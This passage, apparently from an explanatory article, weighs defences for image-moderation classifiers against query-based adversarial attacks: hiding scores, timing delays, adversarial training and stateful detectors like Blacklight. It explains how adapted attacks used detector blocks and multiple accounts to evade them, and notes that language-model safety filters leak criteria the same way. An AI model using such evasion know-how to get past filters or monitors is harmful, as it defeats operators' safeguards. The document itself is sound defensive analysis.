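More seriously, the comparison covers only score-based attacks. Gradient confusion keeps the top class unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and run HopSkipJump on the labels. At best, the defence makes the scores useless to the attacker, which the operator could also achieve by withholding them.

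The scores are worth keeping because honest users need them, but the defence distorts the scores those users receive too. An average change of 0.58 means that the defence moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The change was meant to stay below 0.5, and the excess may come from adjustments made after the main calculation. The defence also takes about 15 per cent more computing time.

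### Generic errors and private logs

Hiding written detail inconveniences users less, because most of them don't need to know the model's input size or the name of an image library. An operator can give every failed upload the same short message and status code and keep the details in an internal log. A random reference number lets support staff find the log entry without revealing the cause to the user.

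The operator also has to remove details wherever messages leave the organisation. In the Proofpoint case, the filter's scores reached outsiders through another company's mail server. A product installed on the customer's computer is harder to protect, because the customer can turn on its logs or take it apart.

Few experiments have compared searches with and without the leaked text, so it is hard to say how much hiding it slows an attack. Hiding a score from a header can help a lot, because the attacker would otherwise get a new score with every query. Hiding a resize setting helps less, because Sitawarin and colleagues could infer common settings from about 50 labels.

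Identical messages may also arrive at different times, as with the login server built by Dunsche and colleagues. An operator who replaces several error messages with one should therefore check the length and timing of the replies.

Vague error messages hurt users with ordinary problems. Someone whose upload fails because the file is too large can't fix it if the site doesn't give the reason. The site can safely publish its size limit on a help page, and it can check file sizes before running the model so that a size error reveals nothing about the model's decision.

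### Constant time and random delays

If every reply takes the same time, an attacker learns nothing from the timing. A service can do this by holding fast replies until a fixed deadline. Any reply that misses the deadline still reveals that its input was slow, so the deadline must be late enough for the slowest input, and every reply must wait that long.

On a small chip, where the variation is only a few clock cycles per active unit, the wait can be short. For non-maximum suppression (NMS), it can be far longer. A picture of one person may need only 39 comparisons, while a picture that produces 1,000 boxes that don't overlap needs 499,500 comparisons because NMS deletes none of them. If every comparison took equally long, a constant-time version would make this step take almost 13,000 times as long as necessary for the first picture.

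Biton and colleagues say that the common greedy version of NMS can take many minutes or even hours on ordinary equipment in the worst case. A constant-time version would always take that long, so it would be too slow for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians. An operator could instead limit the number of boxes. With at most 100 boxes, NMS never needs more than 4,950 comparisons, but the detector may miss objects in a crowded scene.

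A random delay doesn't make every query take as long as the slowest one, but it has to be about as large as the timing differences it hides. Even then, Biton and colleagues add, it doesn't always prevent leakage. If each delay is independent, the attacker can average it away like any other noise, and some delays are even easier to remove. If the service adds between 0 and 100 milliseconds, with every value equally likely, the attacker can send the same picture 49 times and keep the shortest reading, which will on average be only 2 milliseconds above the time without a delay. Honest users wait an extra 50 milliseconds on average. Network delays would make the attacker's reading less exact.

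Noise designed for a particular signal can be more efficient. In *Defensive ML*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to disguise two signals inside a computer, its memory access time and its power consumption. They tested the disguise on attackers who had trained on the disguised signals, a much harder test than using attackers who had seen only undisguised ones. They cite an earlier defence for web traffic that still let attackers identify the correct website out of 95 in 38 to 42 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent by guessing.

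For memory timing, Nam and colleagues report a high level of security with half the slowdown of a traditional defence. For power consumption, they report better security with 70 per cent of the extra power. But these attackers were trying to read encryption keys or identify running programs, so the results don't show how well the method would protect an image service.

The best solution may be to remove the variable step, for example by switching to one of the newer detectors that work without NMS. Replacing the detector is a one-time expense, whereas a delay slows every query. Other leaks would remain, though, and the attacker could still use the labels. Networks that stop early on easy pictures are designed to reply faster on those pictures, so a constant response time would remove that benefit.

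### What users and auditors need to know

The photo site could go further and hide its decisions by answering every upload with "thank you" and quietly removing the offending ones. This would usually be illegal in the European Union, because Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosting services to tell users when they remove content or restrict its visibility for being illegal or against the service's terms.

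The site must give the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal, and say whether it used automated means. The explanation must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must let the user appeal effectively. "Your picture could not be posted" would not meet this standard. "Our automatic check found nudity in your picture", with the relevant rule and information about appeals, would come much closer.

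Article 17 therefore guarantees the attacker a hard label and usually a category. It doesn't require the platform to disclose a score, a threshold or the name of its model, so the platform can still hide the details that would most help an attacker's search. It also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms needn't explain their decisions to spammers.

More detailed explanations can reveal a model's weights. Suppose the spam filter explains a decision by listing how much each feature contributed to the score. Feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and the attacker knows xᵢ because they wrote the message, so they can divide the contribution by xᵢ to get wᵢ. If no feature is zero, one explanation reveals all 100 weights, which would otherwise take 101 queries with exact scores.

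A map of how strongly each pixel raises or lowers an image's score may be the gradient itself, which attackers otherwise need many queries to estimate. An explanation such as "this message would have passed without the link" can be even more useful to an attacker, because it describes a change that gets the message through.

But users often need this kind of detail to correct a mistake, and auditors need it to find out whether a model treats some groups unfairly. The operator can reduce this conflict by controlling who gets the detail and how often. A search needs thousands of new scores, so a single score from a human reviewer during an appeal helps an attacker far less than a score in every automatic reply. Auditors can receive exact scores for a fixed set of pictures under a confidentiality agreement. Limiting how often detail is released doesn't protect a complete list of weights, because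 an attacker needs to get the list only once.

### Secrecy or a more robust model

The main argument for hiding outputs is that it is easy to do and makes attacks take more work. Removing a score from a header takes one configuration change and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Many attackers are also less persistent than researchers, and may give up if a search takes 50,000 queries instead of 1,000. NIST reports that attackers altered phishing pages with simple cropping and blurring, which is consistent with this, although they may not have needed to work harder.

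The argument against relying on hidden or blurred outputs comes from cryptography. A well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and the owner can quickly replace a stolen key. A classifier has no comparable key. Its answers gradually reveal how it works, and a retrained model often has the same weaknesses as the old one because it learned the same task from much the same data.

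An operator can instead try to make the model itself harder to fool, usually by adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Qin and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise, using larger photographs. They allowed the attacker up to 10,000 queries per photograph and a free choice of how many readings to average.

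| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Square Attack failed | Gradient estimation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with noise | 73.0% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.6% | 15.9% | 72.4% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 58.2% | 38.6% | 86.4% |

Adversarial training stopped most of the gradient-estimation attacks, but Square Attack still succeeded on 84 per cent of pictures. The training also lowered accuracy for honest users by more than 13 percentage points. The trade-off was better on small colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 96.6 to 89.5 per cent and Square Attack failed on about half of the pictures, up from 2 per cent.

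Combining training and noise worked best in these tests, partly because the trained model could tolerate stronger noise. The results therefore don't support relying on a robust model alone, at least not for large photographs. The results date from 2021, and both attacks and training methods have changed since. If an operator can't accept the loss of accuracy, hiding unnecessary detail is still worthwhile, as long as tests of the model assume the attacker may discover that detail.

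MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends reducing the detail of a model's outputs, a mitigation it calls "Passive AI Output Obfuscation". It also recommends limiting what the operator publishes about the system and making the model itself more robust, without choosing between these approaches.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, puts more emphasis on making the model itself robust. For evasion attacks, it lists adversarial training and two methods that can prove a model's answer won't change within a certain distance of an input. One, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. NIST warns that all three reduce accuracy or need more computing power. It treats query limits and side-channel protection mainly as ways to stop attackers from copying a model, and warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

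## Does checking and blocking inputs help, or does it leak more?

An operator can check inputs as well as hide outputs. A format check rejects uploads that aren't valid pictures of an allowed type and size. An adversarial-input detector checks a single picture for signs of tampering and may stop a finished adversarial example. A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones, so it can stop a long search but not an attacker who prepares a picture on a surrogate model and sends it once.

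All of these checks give the attacker something new to observe, because a blocked upload is also a response.

### One format for every upload

The photo site could convert every upload to a 224-by-224 JPEG with fixed settings and discard everything else in the file. Picture files often contain extras besides pixels, such as a transparent layer or an instruction to rotate the picture, and programs handle these extras differently. An attacker could send two files with the same pixels but different extras and compare the labels to work out which program the site uses. If the site discards the extras first, the model receives the same picture both times and the attacker learns nothing from comparing the labels.

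The site could also publish the converted picture instead of the original. People would then see exactly what the model judged, which would defeat the image-scaling attack, in which shrinking a picture changes its content. But few users would accept such small pictures, and publishing a larger version would bring the problem back.

Converting uploads to a single format doesn't make the model robust, because the model's decision boundary stays the same. The attacker can upload images that are already the right size, or treat the conversion as one more preprocessor to identify. A single format also helps the attacker slightly, because what they learn from one upload applies to all the others.

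### Pictures that look adversarial

A detector that judges one picture at a time is a classifier with two classes, "ordinary" and "adversarial". The attacker must then find a picture that the model misclassifies and the detector labels "ordinary", which is harder but often possible. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) note in *Blacklight* that later attacks had beaten nearly all the defences proposed against attackers who can see the whole model.

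Label-based attacks work close to the decision boundary, and some detectors look for this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes one that flags an account if many of its pictures get nearly equal top two scores from the model. The paper objects that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success. Such a detector could also flag honest users whose pictures are often borderline, such as someone who uploads many beach photographs.

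### How Blacklight recognises a search

Attackers who search with queries have to send many nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed catching them by storing each account's queries and looking for near copies. A year later, Blacklight used one store for all users, so an attacker couldn't escape it by switching accounts.

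Comparing whole pictures would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one photograph with a million others. Blacklight therefore reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Round every pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Put the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. (For larger photographs, the window has 50 values.) A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows.
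3. Combine each window with a secret value and turn it into a hash, a number that doesn't reveal what was in the window.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with the stored ones, and flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

If two small pictures differ by one brightness step in every pixel value, about one value in 50 crosses a rounding limit. A window of 20 values therefore stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The fingerprints share about 33 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight flags the second picture. If the pictures differ by two steps, the fingerprints share only about 22 hashes and the second picture passes.

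Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four classifiers, which recognised digits, traffic signs, small photographs and larger photographs. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack finished, most of them after two to seven queries and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. When it rejected all the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures.

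Some of the attacks were weak to begin with. Without Blacklight, fewer than half of the attempts finished within 100,000 queries in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and classifier.

Blacklight also has to empty its store periodically, perhaps once a day, and a patient attacker could wait for the next reset after every block. On small photographs, the fastest attack would have needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one a day.

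The low rate of false alarms is harder to rely on, because it was measured on research collections in which few pictures resemble each other. A photo site receives bursts of nearly identical snapshots and many copies of the same popular picture. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. Averaged over five attacks on a classifier of larger photographs, 42 per cent of the queries that Blacklight flagged were harmless, and most of the harmless ones were camera stills.

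### A block is also an answer

If the photo site blocks an upload for being too similar to an earlier one, the attacker learns that the difference between them is below the detector's threshold. If a copy that differs slightly more gets through, the threshold lies between those two differences. The detector is in effect a second service that returns hard labels, in this case about similarity.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this leak against Blacklight and three other stateful detectors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). They adapted existing attacks to use the blocks to estimate how different queries must be from one another, then keep them just different enough to pass. For every combination of dataset and query-blocking detector, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. Other adapted attacks succeeded less often.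 HopSkipJump, for example, succeeded on half of the larger photographs when Blacklight was in use.

An older way to avoid detection, randomly rotating, shifting and zooming the queries, had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in most cases. The adapted attacks therefore gained a lot from the blocks, although they also differed from the older method in other ways. At typical commercial prices, the extra queries added at most about $18 to the cost of an attack.

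Feng and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, making Blacklight flag pictures even when they were less alike. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of ordinary pictures. On a site with a million uploads a day, that would be 7,000 more wrongly blocked pictures. Combining Blacklight with another detector didn't stop the attacks either. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate and examine how it trades off against false alarms.

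Hiding the blocks would not have been enough to protect Blacklight either. Lee and colleagues found a way to make pictures that look alike but have different fingerprints, and the method needed little probing of the detector.

Several later defences look at the whole series of queries. The defence in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one. The links between attack queries tend to form a tree, because the attacker surrounds one picture with altered copies, moves a step and repeats this. Ordinary uploads form no such pattern. The adapted attacks from 2023 succeeded 4.08 per cent of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight. The defence wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of ordinary queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a detector that caught six adapted attacks within an average of three queries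 and let none succeed.

The detector by Lee and colleagues first looks for similar queries, using secret random rounding to make its threshold harder to find. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector checks whether the model's scores for them follow a pattern over time. The scores tend to drift as an attack progresses, but they should not drift for similar, harmless pictures. On the larger photographs, 6 per cent of the queries the detector flagged were harmless, compared with 42 per cent for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues also report that adapted attacks failed to produce an adversarial example.

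Harmless pictures might also show a drift. For example, if someone walks slowly towards a camera, the scores for successive frames may well rise steadily. In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which would have removed any such pattern. A smaller test with successive stills also produced no false alarms, but it used only 100 sequences of 50 pictures.

These later defences were tested by their own developers. Blacklight had also stopped every attack in its developers' main tests, and three years passed before anyone published attacks that exploited its blocks effectively. The newer results are encouraging, but they don't yet show that these detectors will hold up better than Blacklight did.

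Safety filters on language models have a similar weakness, because each decision to block or allow a text reveals something about the filter's criteria.

### What a shared store reveals about other users

Blacklight's shared store makes the defense harder to evade with several accounts, but it also leaks information between users. If someone uploads a picture for the first time and the site blocks it as a near copy, another user has probably uploaded it before.

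In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 2,000 small photographs. They sent 1,000 of them to a classifier protected by Blacklight, to stand in for other people's queries. They then acted as the attacker, submitting all 2,000 and guessing that the blocked ones were those already in the store, and every guess was right.

The attacker needs a copy of the picture, or something very close to it, and can't use the method to reconstruct a picture they have never seen. The block doesn't reveal who uploaded the picture, but it could still do harm, for example by letting someone who holds a confidential photograph find out whether anyone else has sent it to the service. The attacker's own upload goes into the store too, so they get only one clear result per picture until the next reset.

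A separate store for each account removes this leak, but an attacker can then spread the search over several accounts. Feng and colleagues did this against the 2019 detector, which bans an account once it finds too many similar queries. Their attacks on small photographs needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, and nearly all succeeded. An operator therefore has to choose between protecting users' privacy from other users and making multi-account attacks harder.

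### Why rejected uploads cost more

Attackers also have to consider uploads that the moderation model itself rejects, whether or not they resemble earlier ones. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q × c + R × p

where Q is the total number of queries, c the basic cost of a query, R the number of rejected queries and p the extra cost of each rejection. If rejections can cost the attacker the account, p can be much larger than c.

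Most attacks do not account for the difference. The table shows how many queries four label-based attacks needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 on ResNet-50. The last column gives the number of accounts each attack would need on a photo site that suspends an account after 20 rejections.

| Attack | Total queries | Rejected queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 249 |
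| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 193 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 77 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 48 |

Attackers can reduce the number of rejections by sending more pictures that the site accepts. Suppose the decision boundary lies at one of 1,024 points on a line between an accepted picture and a rejected one. Bisection finds it in ten queries, about five of which the site rejects. An attacker who instead starts at the accepted picture and moves one point at a time finds the boundary with a single rejection, but needs about 500 accepted uploads on average. Avoiding four rejections this way is worthwhile only if a rejection is more than about 125 times as bad for the attacker as an accepted upload.

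This works for measuring distances to the boundary, but not for the altered copies that HopSkipJump sends to estimate a direction, because each reply carries too little information to replace many others. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced HopSkipJump's rejections by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while accepted queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. They had more success with RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. Their version got 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer rejections than the original but needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many accepted queries. It also evaded a commercial detector of indecent pictures with 2.2 times fewer rejections.

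*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, argues that even a few hundred rejected queries are enough to alert a defender. This is plausible if the queries come from a single account, but less so if the attacker spreads them over many. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) later introduced attacks that minimise the total cost of queries instead of only the number of expensive ones.

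Penalizing rejected uploads may work well with stateful detection. The penalties push the attacker towards long series of accepted uploads, which are the near copies that a stateful detector looks for.

### How to respond to a flagged query

When a stateful detector flags a query, the operator has to decide how to respond. The table compares three options by what they reveal and how they affect an honest user flagged by mistake.

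| Response | What an attacker learns | Harm to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Visible block | Which query was too similar, immediately | Loses one upload, but knows it |
| Delayed ban | That some earlier query was too similar | Loses the account |
| Silent fallback | Little at first, more from repeated queries | Gets a wrong or late answer, perhaps without knowing |

Blacklight uses visible blocks because a false alarm does little damage and the method still works if the attacker has many accounts. Attacks by Feng and colleagues later showed how much those blocks can reveal. A vague rejection message wouldn't hide a block completely, because an attacker can compare what happens to similar and dissimilar pictures.

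A delayed ban reveals less. If the site reviews accounts once a day, the attacker learns at most one bit about that day's queries from whether they are banned, however many they sent. But the site keeps returning correct labels until the ban, and HopSkipJump needed only 1,752 queries in the test above, so an attacker could finish within a day. The delay has to be long enough to hide which query caused the ban and short enough to interrupt the search, which may be impossible against a fast attack. Banning accounts also makes false alarms more serious, since an honest user could lose years of photographs.

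With a silent fallback, the site appears to answer normally but returns something less useful, such as a random label. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker may recognise random labels by studying how the replies are distributed. A random label can also let the attacker succeed by chance, if it causes the photo site to accept and publish a prohibited picture unaltered. Adding noise to the input instead has the drawbacks of random noise in general.

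A safer fallback for the photo site would be to hold the picture for a human reviewer. This delays honest users and costs the site money, and the attacker may infer from the delay that the detector has flagged the picture. But the reviewer can stop a prohibited picture even if the model would have accepted it.

For most uploads, a visible block is probably still the fairest response, because an honest user can see what happened and appeal. The site could limit the leak by sending an account to a reviewer after a few blocks, before the user has seen enough to locate the threshold. An attacker with many accounts could still combine the results from all of them.
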